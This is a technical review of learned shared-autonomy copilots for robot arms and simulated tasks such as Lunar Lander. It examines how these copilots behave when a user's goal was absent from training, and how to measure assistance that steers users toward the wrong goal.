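# How learned shared-autonomy systems handle goals absent from training

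## Shared autonomy without a list of goals

In shared autonomy, a person and an automated controller jointly operate one machine, such as a robot arm or a drone. The person, or user, knows what the machine should achieve. The controller, which recent work often calls a copilot, takes over some of the fine motion and corrects some of the user's errors. Engineers use shared autonomy when the machine is too hard for a person to control alone and the task depends too much on the user's wishes to be fully automated.

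The copilot has no direct access to the user's goal and can respond only to joystick movements and sensor readings. Early systems worked from a list of goals the user might have. Many newer copilots need no list because they learn from recorded demonstrations or rewards, but their training still covers only some goals. When the user has a goal outside that training, the copilot may still help, may leave the user with plain manual control, or may move the machine toward a goal it was trained on.

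Wheelchair-mounted robot arms show why people want the help. Kinova's JACO arm has six joints and a gripper, so full control takes seven independent motions, but its joystick has only three axes. Users therefore press buttons to switch between separate control modes for moving the hand, turning the wrist and working the fingers. For *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching* (2016), Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa interviewed three people who used the arm daily at home. All three had trouble with the switching, and users often gave up on basic tasks such as eating and left them to caregivers. The researchers then asked six able-bodied people to dial 911, pour water and unscrew a jar with a similar arm. Switching took 17.4% of their time, and they had not become noticeably quicker at it after half an hour and an average of more than 100 switches.

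A two-axis joystick, common on electric wheelchairs, makes the problem worse because it needs at least four control modes. *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (Losey, Jeon and colleagues, 2021) describes how a user cuts off a piece of tofu and picks it up. Even without mistakes, the user has to line up the fork in one mode, tilt it in a second, lower it in a third, return to the second to straighten it, and return to the third to stab the tofu.

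### Inferring the goal from a list

The older remedy has two steps, which Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation*, call prediction and arbitration. For prediction, the robot holds a set of candidate goals, typically objects it could grasp, and computes how probable each one is given the user's movements so far. The calculation assumes that people move fairly efficiently, so a cup becomes less probable if the user's path would be a wasteful way to reach it. The robot selects the most probable candidate and plans its next motion toward it. The set of candidates can change from day to day, as it must when the objects on a dining table change, but the robot can still choose only from the current set.

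Arbitration then mixes the two commands. In the notation of Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022), in *SARI*, the executed action is

a = β·a_robot + (1−β)·a_user

where a_user is the motion the user commands, a_robot is the motion the robot computes, and β is the arbitration weight, a number from 0 to 1. At β = 0 the user has full control, and at β = 1 the robot does. Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that β should depend on how good the prediction is. Their user study gave a reason for caution about high values: people liked aggressive help on tasks that were very hard to do by hand, but preferred timid help when the robot had predicted the wrong goal.

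In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) had the robot keep a probability for every listed goal, rather than pick one, and look for the motion with the lowest expected cost across all of them. If a cup and a block both lie ahead, moving ahead is useful for either, so the robot can start helping before the user's choice is clear. Ten people with robotics experience used this method and the older blending method to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with the new method and used the joystick less. On a preference scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (the new method), they averaged 2.9. This lean toward blending was not statistically significant in so small a group, but several comments were about unexpected motion and loss of control, even though every object the users wanted was on the list.

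Now take an object off the list. Suppose the robot's candidates are a cup straight ahead and a plate to the right, while the user wants the refrigerator handle, off to the left. The user pushes left. Say that this push has a probability of 0.02 if the user wants the cup and 0.002 if the user wants the plate. Both fit badly. But Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, divides by the total over the listed goals only:

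P(cup | push left) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.002) ≈ 0.91

The two goals start out equally likely. The sum has no term for the refrigerator, so the robot assigns the cup a probability of 91%, even though the evidence counts against it.

The hand's motion then depends on the robot's confidence, β. In the blending method that Javdani and colleagues used for comparison, β is 1 − d/D, where d is the distance to the nearest target and D is a cutoff beyond which β is zero. With a cutoff of 50 cm and the hand 15 cm short of the cup, β is 0.7. If the user commands 10 cm per second to the left and the robot computes 10 cm per second forward, the hand moves 7 cm per second forward and only 3 to the left. As the hand gets closer to the cup, β rises and the pull gets stronger. Even at β = 0.7, the hand keeps advancing at 4 cm per second if the user pulls straight back at full speed. With equal top speeds, the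 user can halt the arm only when β is one half or less. Herlant, Weinstein-Raun and Srinivasa warn in *Shared Control in Modal Teleoperation* that the user cannot overpower the robot when it is confident and wrong.

If the route to the refrigerator had stayed more than 50 cm from every listed object, β would have been zero and the user would have had ordinary manual control, with all its switching. So a missing goal produces steering, meaning assistance that moves the outcome away from the user's goal and toward another, only when the path runs near a listed object. Jonnavittula and colleagues, who also open with the refrigerator case, add that a system with a fixed list will keep making the same error however often the user repeats the task.

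### Why researchers dropped the list

A short list of goals suits a table with a few graspable objects, but not many other settings. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, point out that the set of goals may be large, unknown or changing, and that goal inference often becomes reliable only once the user is close to the goal, when most of the work is done. Some goals also vary continuously. For example, a pilot may want to land anywhere along a stretch of ground, and a short list can't include every possible landing spot.

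Other goals are hard to specify in advance, even though a user can easily judge success. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) focused on such tasks in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They also wanted to avoid relying on two models that list-based methods usually assume: one of how the machine moves, and one of how a person behaves when pursuing each goal.

A list of goals helps when it is correct. In the same work, Reddy and colleagues compared copilots that received an explicitly inferred goal with one that received only the user's raw commands. Explicit inference gave better results when the possible goals and the user's behavior were known. Giving up the list reduces performance somewhat on familiar goals, and researchers accept that loss in exchange for flexibility.

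Three families of methods followed.

Copilots trained by reward learn through trial and error, using a score for good outcomes. Reddy and colleagues' copilot treats the user's command as another sensor reading. It then considers the actions it rates highly enough and executes the one closest to the command. Schaff and Walter's copilot instead adds a correction to the command, and its training favors the smallest correction that satisfies requirements that apply whatever the goal, such as not crashing.

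Latent-action interfaces use a learned decoder to turn a joystick position into a coordinated motion of the whole robot arm. One joystick axis might produce stabbing and the other cutting. The user no longer has to switch control modes. *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions* (2019) introduced the idea for assistive arms, and Losey and colleagues developed it further. The decoder learns the available motions from task demonstrations.

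Correctors trained on demonstrations leave the user's controls as they are and adjust each command toward what experts did in similar situations. The best-known example, *To the Noise and Back* (Yoneda, Sun and colleagues, 2023), uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into samples resembling its training data. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) lets such a corrector replace the user's action only when the corrector's action rates better for every goal under consideration.

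Reward-trained copilots, latent-action decoders and the corrector of Yoneda and colleagues can all run without a list of goals. The gate of McMahan and colleagues still needs a set of possible goals, because at every step it compares the user's action with the corrector's across the whole set. If the real set is unknown, it uses stand-in goals. Losey and colleagues also combine their decoder with an automatic pull toward listed goals. With or without such a set, all of these systems depend on which goals the training covered. The method of Yoneda and colleagues assumes that the user's intent has a non-zero likelihood under the learned distribution of behavior, which in practice means that the states or actions the user wants must appear in the demonstrations. A latent-action decoder also learns its motions from demonstrations. Jonnavittula and colleagues compare list-based inference with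 learned input mappings and find that neither can help with the unexpected refrigerator, and that a learned mapping may override the user and force the wrong task.

The dependence looks weakest when the training objective doesn't include a goal. A rule against crashing applies wherever the user is going, and Schaff and Walter argue that their copilot can therefore assist people who change goals midway or make up new ones. McMahan and colleagues make a similar claim for their gate. Both claims are plausible but need testing, because Schaff and Walter's copilot was trained alongside simulated users attempting a specific task, and the gate uses value estimates from an expert trained on a specific range of goals.

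Missing goals are also harder to spot without a list. A person can read a list, notice that the refrigerator is missing and add it. McMahan and colleagues trained their corrector on 10 million state-action pairs for each environment. Nobody could find the missing goals by reading through that data, so they show up only in tests.

### The recurring tests

Most of those tests take place in a few simulated environments.

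Lunar Lander is a two-dimensional game in which the user lands a small spacecraft between two flags, using a main engine and side thrusters. The landing site changes from episode to episode. The user can see the flags, but the copilot receives the craft's position, speed, angle and leg contact without the site's location. An episode ends when the craft comes to rest, crashes, flies out of bounds or runs out of time, usually after 1,000 steps. The game is hard for people. Without help, the 17 participants in Yoneda and colleagues' study landed successfully in 1.8% of episodes, and the eight in McMahan and colleagues' study in 14%. Reddy and colleagues strengthened the craft's legs for their human players because the standard version was too difficult. Success rates are therefore hard to compare across papers, and the change within one study is more informative.

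Lunar Reacher uses the same spacecraft, but the user has to fly to a target floating above the ground. Targets are often near the edge of the screen, where a small overshoot takes the craft out of bounds and counts as a crash. Schaff and Walter used Lunar Reacher to test whether a copilot trained on landing could help with a different task, which requires maneuvers such as flying to a top corner of the screen. Yoneda and colleagues later trained a separate copilot for Lunar Reacher, so of the two papers, only Schaff and Walter's uses it to test a copilot on an unfamiliar task.

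The Reacher arm is a simulated arm with two joints that moves in a plane. The user applies torques to bring its fingertip to a target, and McMahan and colleagues measure performance by the number of targets hit per minute. The task demands more precision than landing the spacecraft between flags, since the target can appear anywhere within the arm's reach.

Testing with human participants is slow and expensive, so much of the evidence comes from simulated users, which are programs that stand in for a person. Reddy and colleagues built the two standard ones by training an expert that knows the landing site and then corrupting its actions. The laggy user repeats its previous action with a fixed probability, as a person with slow reactions might. The noisy user sometimes takes a random action, as if pressing the wrong key. Later papers used the same approach with different settings.

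| Work | Environment | Laggy user: chance of repeating | Noisy user: chance of a random action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Lunar Lander | 0.85 | 0.3 |
| Schaff and Walter | Lunar Lander | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Yoneda and colleagues | Lunar Lander | 0.85 | 0.3 |
| Yoneda and colleagues | Lunar Reacher | 0.85 | 0.6 |

At a setting of 0.85, an action lasts nearly seven steps on average, or about 0.13 seconds at the game's usual speed, before the expert chooses again. McMahan and colleagues also use 85% and 30%, but their simulated users switch between periods of expert and corrupted control.

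Expert programs made laggy or noisy are convenient stand-ins for users, but they are not much like people. To check this, Schaff and Walter recorded nine novices playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate each one. Without a copilot, the imitators crashed in 99.6% of episodes, compared with 56.7% for the laggy user and 79.4% for the noisy one. With a copilot trained with the laggy user, the imitators still crashed in 98.8% of episodes. A copilot trained with the noisy user reduced this to 48.1%, and one trained with the imitators themselves reduced it to 1.5%, although even then they almost never landed between the flags. The laggy and noisy users also keep the same policy whatever the copilot does, whereas people change how they operate a machine once it starts to help them.

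## What counts as an absent goal, and what counts as steering

Papers on shared autonomy use "unknown goal" for several different situations, and a copilot that handles one may fail in another. For example, a copilot that helps land a spacecraft might be trained only on landings at pads 20, 40, 60 and 80 meters from the left edge of the screen.

A hidden goal comes from the same range as the training goals, but the copilot has no sensor reading that identifies it. For example, the user aims for the pad at 40, where the copilot's training included many landings. An in-between goal, such as a pad at 50, lies among the trained goals without matching any of them. An out-of-range goal, such as a pad at 95, lies beyond them. A new kind of task has a goal that the measurement used for the other goals can't describe. For example, a distance along the ground can't specify hovering beside a floating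 target.

A held-out goal is one the designer keeps out of training and uses only for testing. It can be an in-between goal, an out-of-range goal or a new kind of task, but never a hidden goal.

These cases are not ordered by difficulty. A pad at 81 is technically out of range, but it will probably cause less trouble than a pad at 50. Not every case arises in every setting, either. Landing pads lie along a line, but nothing lies between a cup and a refrigerator, so for a robot with a list of objects, every unlisted object is out of range.

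The training range is the set of goals that the demonstrators pursued or, for copilots trained by reward, that the simulated users pursued. Some systems have several parts trained on different ranges, so a goal can be absent from one part's training but present in another's. In one test by McMahan and colleagues, the gate relied on value estimates from an expert that had trained on five target positions, while the test targets could appear anywhere within the arm's reach.

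### Borderline examples

Whether a pad midway between two trained pads counts as an absent goal depends on the width of the pads. If each pad is 25 meters wide, the pads at 40 and 60 both include the ground at 50, and some training flights will have landed there. If each pad is 5 meters wide, no successful training landing came near 50, and every craft that passed low over that spot was moving sideways on its way to 40 or 60. With the narrow pads, the copilot has plenty of relevant data for the start of the descent, when approaches to all three places look alike, but none for the last few meters.

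Published descriptions leave some doubt about how to classify a midway pad. Yoneda and colleagues report picking each landing site in their human experiments from a continuous space. McMahan and colleagues used the same modified game but describe nine possible locations. A midway pad would be a hidden goal under the first description and could be an in-between goal under the second.

A familiar goal reached by an unfamiliar route is harder to classify. Jonnavittula and colleagues note that one person may move the arm straight to a coffee cup, while another takes a detour to avoid obstacles. If the demonstrators always went straight, the cup is a hidden goal but the detour is missing from the data. In *FlashBack*, a paper on a faster successor to the diffusion corrector, Sun, Ji and colleagues (2025) warn that a copilot trained on clean, uniform expert data may reject user motions that are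 safe but unconventional.

The sensible way to settle such cases is to ask what the user would regard as failure. If the copilot straightens the path, a user who only wants the cup loses nothing, but a user moving a full cup around a laptop loses a detour that was part of the goal. Schaff and Walter take this broader view of the goal and leave both the route and the destination to the user. But success rates usually depend only on the destination, so a copilot could override every detour and still get a perfect score.

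The machine's state can also be unfamiliar. Suppose the user lets the craft tumble into a top corner of the screen, where no demonstration went, and then heads for the trained pad at 40. The goal is hidden rather than absent, but the copilot has no examples of what to do from that corner. Yoneda and colleagues list this mismatch as a limitation of their method, though they suspect it isn't critical because corrected actions tend to return the machine to states near the demonstrated ones. This tendency should help a user with a familiar goal, but it could work against a user with an out-of-range goal, who may have good reason to stay in unfamiliar states.

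McMahan and colleagues found a related weakness in their value estimates, which were poor in unfamiliar states unless the expert had started its training episodes from randomized states. So when a copilot fails on the way to a new goal, the cause may be an unfamiliar state rather than the goal. A tester can check by starting the machine in the same state and giving the user a trained goal.

### Which cases the published tests cover

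The claim that a copilot needs no knowledge of the goal space often rests on tests with hidden goals. In a typical example, Yoneda and colleagues had an expert program that could see the goal complete each task for a variety of goals. They then deleted the goal's location from the recordings and trained the copilot on what was left. They tested it on goals drawn from the same range and revealed only to the user. This is good evidence that the copilot can help without receiving the goal, but not that it can handle absent goals, because the demonstrations already included every kind of goal in the test. The design also fits the method's stated assumption that the demonstrations contain what the user wants.

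Sun and colleagues describe their system's assistance as goal-agnostic, meaning that it is defined without reference to any particular goal. However, none of the following tests uses a goal that was absent from training. Their Lunar Lander pad is fixed, so that test involves little uncertainty about the goal. They randomize the positions of a peg and its hole, and of a charger and its socket, in both training and testing. For a real robot arm, operators recorded 180 demonstrations of inserting two pegs, and participants then inserted the same pegs.

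"Generalization" can also mislead, because it may refer to new users rather than new goals. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) reports how copilots perform with simulated users they did not train with, but on the same three assembly tasks. Yoneda and colleagues also mean different users when they say their copilot generalizes.

Tests that exclude a goal are less common. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) gave a simulated JACO arm a list of two goal locations. Eleven people moved the arm to a listed location, moved it to an unlisted one, and poured out a cup at an unlisted one. They did each task without help, with the older blending method, and with a method that returns control when no listed goal explains the user's commands. Because the system starts from a list, the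 study is useful here mainly as an example of how to design such a test.

In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), twelve people used a robot arm in three tabletop scenes. The researchers gave the assistants either extra demonstrations or a library of ready-made skills for the tasks in two scenes, and nothing for the third. They expect copilots that correct individual actions to struggle with behavior outside their training data, but they did not include any of the diffusion correctors or reward-trained copilots in the comparison.

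SAPS complicates the idea of a goal being excluded from training. It blends the user's commands with the output of π0.5, a large robot-control model already trained on other data. The researchers added 10 demonstrations per task, none of them for the third scene's tasks, but the earlier training may well have included similar motions. Users also told SAPS their goal aloud. Whether a goal appeared in the task-specific training is therefore a separate question from whether the system has to infer it.

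The table classifies the main tests by how their test goals relate to their training goals. In Drone Reacher, the user flies a simulated quadrotor to a floating target. In 2D Control, the user pushes a point to one of two corners, and in Block Pushing, an arm pushes a block into one of two zones.

| Work | Test | Relation to training | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Lunar Lander | Landing sites vary in both | Hidden |
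| Schaff and Walter | Lunar Lander, Drone Reacher | Sites or targets vary in both | Hidden |
| Schaff and Walter | Lunar Reacher with the landing copilot | Trained on landing, tested on floating targets | New kind of task |
| Yoneda and colleagues | 2D Control, Lunar Lander, Lunar Reacher, Block Pushing | Same range of goals in both | Hidden |
| Sun and colleagues | Lunar Lander, peg and charger insertion | Fixed pad, or the same insertion tasks in both | Hidden at most |
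| *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* | Three assembly tasks | Same tasks, unfamiliar simulated users | Hidden at most |
| McMahan and colleagues | Lunar Lander | Nine sites in both | Hidden |
| McMahan and colleagues | Reacher arm, targets on a line or in one quadrant | Subsets of the full target range | Hidden |
| McMahan and colleagues | Reacher arm, value estimates from five positions | Targets away from the five positions | In-between or out of range, for the gate |
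| Zurek and colleagues | Simulated arm, unlisted location | Missing from the goal list | Out of range |
| Zurek and colleagues | Simulated arm, pouring | Missing from the list of intents | New kind of task |
| Jonnavittula and colleagues | Robot arm, goals and skills not yet seen | No earlier interaction to learn from | Out of range or new kind of task |
| Fu and colleagues | Robot arm, third scene | No added demonstrations or prepared skills | New kind of task |

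### Measuring steering

A user with a copilot may end up at the wrong goal because the copilot pulled them there or because they were going there anyway. The copilot is steering if, for the same user, goal and starting state, the user ends at another goal more often with assistance than without it.

steering = P(another goal | with assistance) − P(another goal | without assistance)

A positive value means the copilot steers, and a negative value means it prevents wrong endings. The two probabilities have to come from many comparable episodes because nobody can run the same episode both with and without help.

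McMahan and colleagues' experiment with people comes close to this measurement. Eight participants played 90 episodes of Lunar Lander in each condition, without knowing which condition they were in. The diffusion copilot follows the design of Yoneda and colleagues.

| Outcome | Without help | With the diffusion copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Landed at the goal | 14.0% | 68.2% |
| Landed elsewhere | 0.2% | 14.4% |
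| Crashed or flew out of bounds | 85.8% | 3.6% |
| Ran out of time | 0.0% | 13.8% |

Steering is about 14 percentage points by the formula. The copilot also made successful landings nearly five times as common, so success and crash rates alone would have shown only improvement. When the researchers added their gate, landings elsewhere fell to 0.0%.

With the copilot, 17.4% of safe landings were in the wrong place (14.4 out of 82.6), compared with 1.4% without it (0.2 out of 14.2). People flying without help crashed 86% of the time, so any device that keeps them in the air will increase landings in both the wrong place and the right one. But better survival alone would not increase the share of safe landings that were in the wrong place. The comparison is still imperfect, because the few safe landings without help may have come from the easiest episodes or the best players.

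"Landed elsewhere" also covers more than landings at another goal. The misplaced landings should cluster around the other eight sites if the copilot pulls toward sites from its training, and should be scattered if it sets the craft down too early. A record of each touchdown point would distinguish the two. All nine sites were in the training range, so absent goals did not cause the apparent steering in this experiment. To show that absent goals cause steering, a study would have to find more of it with absent goals than with trained ones.

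A copilot can correct the user's commands without steering. Yoneda and colleagues illustrate this with 2D Control, where the simulated user always wants the left corner. Without help, the user reached it in two runs out of ten and ran out of time in the rest. With a moderate forward diffusion ratio γ, which controls how much influence the copilot has, most runs reached the left corner. With γ close to its maximum, the runs split evenly between left and right. The copilot changed the user's commands at both settings, but only the high one made the user end at the wrong corner more often, from zero to about half of runs.

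Other copilots obstruct users without steering them. In Block Pushing, an expert simulated user succeeded in 99% of episodes alone and in 94.7% with the copilot. The remaining episodes (1% and 5.3%) all timed out, so the block never ended up in the wrong zone. Schaff and Walter report a more extreme case in Drone Reacher. A copilot trained with a laggy simulated user reduced that user's crashes from 23.4% to 0.8% of episodes, but it also reduced successes from 67.6% to 6.0%. The remaining 93% of episodes with the copilot timed out. This copilot badly fails a user who needs to reach the target, but it stabilized the drone rather than taking it to another target.

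Timeouts can also hide steering. Yoneda and colleagues sort Lunar Lander episodes into successes, crashes and "floats," in which the craft stays intact and in bounds but doesn't complete the task in time. A craft that settled gently in the wrong place would count as a float. Among their human participants, floats rose from 0% to 6.5% with the copilot, but we can't tell from that figure alone how many were misplaced landings.

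A simulated user that gives no commands shows where the copilot goes by itself. In Block Pushing, this user never moves the block without the copilot. With it, the block reached the designated correct zone in 40.7% of episodes, and 6.7% ran out of time, which leaves 52.7% in the other zone. This result shows a strong default that could take over when a real user's commands are weak or ambiguous, but it isn't steering, because the simulated user has no goal.

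Another difficulty is that people adapt to the copilot, such as by pushing harder when it resists them. Schaff and Walter used practice sessions and randomized the order of conditions, which keeps this adaptation from being confused with ordinary improvement at the game. Users may also change their minds about the goal. In Lunar Lander, the goal is fixed because the user is told to land between the flags. In a kitchen, a person who wanted another cup may settle for the blue one if the robot keeps drifting toward it, and a tester who asks about the goal only afterward would record this as a success.

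### Guiding users on purpose

Some researchers want the robot to change the user's mind. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot arm that tries to guide users to a better goal, for instance when they are reaching for a bottle that is too heavy for the robot, and gives way if they insist.

The method depends on the user's adaptability, α, which is the probability that the user switches to a different goal when the robot appears to be heading for it. The robot moves toward its preferred goal and estimates α, which is initially unknown, from the user's joystick input. If the user keeps pushing the other way, the estimate falls and the robot eventually moves toward the user's goal. If the user follows, the estimate rises and the robot continues toward its preferred goal.

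The rewards determine how long the robot persists. It receives 11 points for reaching its preferred goal and 10 for reaching the other, and it loses 0.32 points for each step of clear disagreement. Ignoring discounting, the penalties total 0.96 points after three steps, just under the one point it gains by reaching its preferred goal instead of the other. A fourth step raises the total to 1.28, so the robot can benefit from briefly suggesting its goal but not from prolonged disagreement.

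In the experiment, 51 people used the arm to clear two bottles from a table. Each person said which bottle they wanted to take first, and the researchers then designated the other as better. With the adaptive robot, 9 of 16 people ended the final trial at the designated bottle, and 12 of 16 did so at least once in three trials. With a compliant robot, which followed the user's preference, only 2 of 17 changed goals. A third robot always went to the designated bottle. People trusted it significantly less than the adaptive robot, but trust did not differ significantly between the adaptive and compliant robots.

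The adaptive robot steers strongly when measured against the goal users started with. The definition covers outcomes, so steering can be intentional or even beneficial. But this experiment differs from accidental steering. There was a reason for the robot to favor the other bottle, whereas a diffusion copilot moves toward common behavior whether or not that behavior is better for the user. The researchers also warned participants that the robot "has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. Finally, users could overcome the steering by insisting on their original goal. Insisting has no such effect on the corrector of Yoneda and colleagues, which takes only the current state and command as inputs, so a user who has been pushing left for ten seconds has no more influence than one who has just started.

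### Whether users notice

If users could reliably tell when a copilot was redirecting them, they could switch it off or resist it. The evidence on whether they can tell is indirect, and it suggests that ordinary questionnaires are a poor way to find out.

Schaff and Walter compared their copilot with a placebo that left every command unchanged, without telling the 16 participants which was which. In Lunar Lander, participants rated the copilot as more responsive and more consistent, although the placebo was as responsive to their commands as possible. Schaff and Walter suggest that unfamiliarity with the craft's dynamics may explain the consistency ratings. Yoneda and colleagues' participants, who also didn't know when they had help, likewise rated the copilot as more responsive than direct control. People seem to call a machine responsive when it does what they hoped for, even if it alters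 their commands to do so.

McMahan and colleagues asked two more specific questions: how much control participants felt they had, and how much they believed their inputs affected the craft's path. On the second question, the gated copilot scored about the same as no help and significantly better than the ungated one. So people did sense that they had less influence with the ungated copilot, which more often landed them in the wrong place. But it also caused many more timeouts, and we can't tell from the ratings which problem people were reacting to.

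Questionnaires can miss steering. In Zurek and colleagues' two unfamiliar tasks, the older blending method pulled the arm toward a listed goal near the user's path. People made larger errors and pressed more keys with it than with the method that returned control to them. Yet they gave low ratings to both methods, and to having no help, on whether the robot understood them and whether its assistance was useful.

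Users' free comments are more revealing. Fu and colleagues report that users complained that SAPS "often resisted their inputs" and that CASPER, a system that guesses the user's task and then carries it out automatically, "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal." Users can easily spot an arm moving toward the wrong object, particularly when they have to stop it. They would probably find it much harder to distinguish a small sideways push on a fast spacecraft they can barely fly from their own mistakes.

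In a direct study, researchers would ask users after every episode whether the machine went where they were trying to take it, and compare their answers with the recorded commands. Some episodes should use a placebo copilot, since people may also blame the copilot for their own errors.

### What a sound held-out test needs

Lunar Lander with nine landing sites would suit a test of absent goals. A researcher could train a copilot on seven sites and leave out the fifth, which lies between trained sites, and the ninth, which lies outside their range. The paper should name the excluded sites and confirm that they were absent from the training of every learned component, including the expert behind any value estimates. Confirming this may be impossible for a large pretrained model, in which case the researcher can only search the pretraining data for similar tasks.

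Each user then needs to fly to each site with and without the copilot. Steering is the increase in the wrong-goal rate when the copilot assists, so the unassisted runs provide the baseline. They also show whether the new goal is harder to reach even without assistance. Runs to trained sites show how much the copilot steers when the goal was in training. In a hypothetical example, assistance raises the wrong-goal rate from 1% to 5% at trained sites and from 1% to 30% at excluded ones. Steering is then 4 percentage points at the trained sites and 29 at the excluded ones, and the 25-point difference is the part attributable to the goal's absence.

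The test users should include a competent one, because an impaired user gains so much from basic stabilization that the gain can hide a pull toward the wrong place. If a user never fails alone, the copilot caused any failure that occurs with it. McMahan and colleagues' expert program landed successfully in 100% of episodes alone and 93.3% with the diffusion copilot. Only 0.3% of the assisted episodes were crashes, so more than 6% ended in a timeout or a misplaced landing. Not every user labeled "expert" is this competent. Yoneda and colleagues' expert for Lunar Reacher reached the target only 49% of the time without help, so its failures would be as hard to interpret as a beginner's.

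An impaired user is just as necessary, because the copilot is meant for impaired users. Their noisy or delayed commands also carry less information about the goal, so the copilot's default behavior has more influence. A copilot might let an expert land at the excluded site but take an impaired user elsewhere.

Finally, the results should separate arrivals at the wrong goal from crashes and timeouts, and say where the wrong arrivals happened. General measures of quality can be misleading. Zurek and colleagues scored the efficiency of each motion by its squared velocities, and the blending method looked more efficient than the others on the pouring task, even though it had smoothly forced some users to the wrong location and prevented them from pouring. Their study clearly excludes a goal from training and includes an unassisted baseline and a familiar goal for comparison, but it measures deviation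 from a reference path instead of counting arrivals at the wrong goal. McMahan and colleagues' human experiment counts misplaced landings separately, but the copilot had trained on every landing site.

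## Why correctors trained on demonstrations pull toward familiar behavior

A corrector trained on demonstrations moves each command toward what an expert would have done, as if any difference were a mistake. This helps a clumsy user who has the same goal as the experts. But a user with a new goal may send the same command on purpose. The corrector receives only the command and the machine's state, so it makes the same change in both cases.

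The diffusion copilot of Yoneda and colleagues is the best system for studying the pull toward familiar behavior, because its mathematics is simple enough to work through by hand and most later correctors build on it.

### Partial diffusion step by step

The method starts with recordings of successful behavior. Yoneda and colleagues recorded a ready-made scripted expert for 2D Control and trained an expert program for each of the other tasks. They discarded the failed episodes and deleted the goal from the rest. An expert that knows the goal does roughly one thing in a given state, but with the goal deleted, the recordings contain several different actions for the same state. In 2D Control, some runs head from the middle of the floor to the left corner and others to the right, so the actions recorded in the middle form two clusters, or modes.

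In *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics*, Yoneda (2024) writes that each mode "loosely represents user's intent." The original paper describes modes the same way and adds that one can regard "the actions outside of the cluster as being undesirable." This is reasonable for a user who wants one of the demonstrated goals, but it doesn't account for a user whose action lies outside every cluster because the goal is new.

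The denoiser is a small neural network. During training, the researchers add random noise to a recorded action, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy action, the machine's state and the noise level. Yoneda and colleagues set the number of noise levels, K, to 50. Because the network can predict noise, it can also remove it a little at a time. When it starts from pure noise and works down through all 50 levels, it produces a new action that an expert might have taken in that state.

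Used this way, the network would take over completely, since nothing in the process depends on the user. Yoneda and colleagues therefore run only part of it. They take the user's action, add noise up to level k = γK, and then denoise for the same number of steps. The noising formula is

a_noisy = √ᾱ_k · a_user + √(1 − ᾱ_k) · ε

where ε is a random draw from a standard bell curve and ᾱ_k, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much of the original action survives at level k. It starts near 1 and falls as k rises.

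The forward diffusion ratio γ sets the copilot's influence. At γ = 0, the machine executes the user's command unchanged. At γ = 1, the noise wipes out the command, and the copilot acts alone. At moderate settings, the noise blurs the command's fine detail but leaves its general direction, and the denoiser fills in the detail from the demonstrations. The copilot also draws new noise at every step, so the same command in the same state can lead to different actions.

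Yoneda and colleagues describe the choice of γ as a trade-off between fidelity (how close the executed action stays to the user's command) and conformity (how likely the executed action is under the demonstrations). More noise increases conformity and reduces fidelity. Some loss of fidelity is welcome when the user's goal was demonstrated, because the copilot mostly discards error, but conformity has no value in itself when the goal is new.

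### What the displacement bound promises

The method comes with a formal limit on how far the copilot can move an action. Meng and colleagues derived it for a similar technique that turns rough sketches into realistic images. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖a_user − a_executed‖² ≤ σ² · (𝒦σ² + d + 2√(−d · log δ) − 2 log δ)

Here σ is the noise scale at the level where noising stops, d is the number of components in the action, and 𝒦 is a limit on the size of the denoiser's output. With δ = 0.05, the bound holds at least 95% of the time. The right-hand side shrinks toward zero with σ, so a copilot that adds little noise will probably make only small changes.

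The bound limits the size of a correction but not its direction, so a correction can satisfy it while moving the machine away from the user's goal. The bound also applies to each action separately, so small corrections can add up over an episode, which in Lunar Lander can last 1,000 steps. If the copilot adds a constant sideways acceleration of 0.1 meters per second squared, the craft is ½ × 0.1 × 10² = 5 meters off course after 10 seconds.

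Two technical points weaken the limit further. 𝒦 is a worst-case figure for all possible inputs, so the limit is no tighter for a command the copilot handles well than for one it handles badly. Meng and colleagues' derivation also assumes a different way of adding noise from the one the copilot uses. Yoneda and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the intuition carries over. It probably does, but that makes the formula a guide to how displacement grows with noise, not a basis for a safety guarantee.

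### A worked example with two clusters

Suppose in some state the demonstrators pushed either hard left or hard right, equally often. Their actions cluster at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The user has a new goal that calls for a gentle push to the right, so they command 0.3. Assume the denoiser has learned the demonstrations perfectly.

With light noise (ᾱ = 0.99), the command shrinks slightly, to √0.99 × 0.3 ≈ 0.2985, and gains noise with a spread of √0.01 = 0.1. The same noising would put the right-hand cluster at 0.995 with a spread of √(0.99 × 0.1² + 0.01) ≈ 0.141. The noisy command is typically about 5 of these wider spreads from the right-hand cluster and 9 from the left-hand one. It fits both clusters badly but fits the right-hand one far better, so the action ends up on the right more than 99% of the time.

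The denoiser then has to place the action within that cluster. It has two pieces of information, which are about equally precise: the noisy command, with a spread of 0.1, and the cluster, also with a spread of 0.1. The best estimate is therefore about halfway between them:

1 + 0.5 × (0.2985 − 0.995) ≈ 0.65

On average, the user asks for 0.3 and gets 0.65, more than twice the push they wanted.

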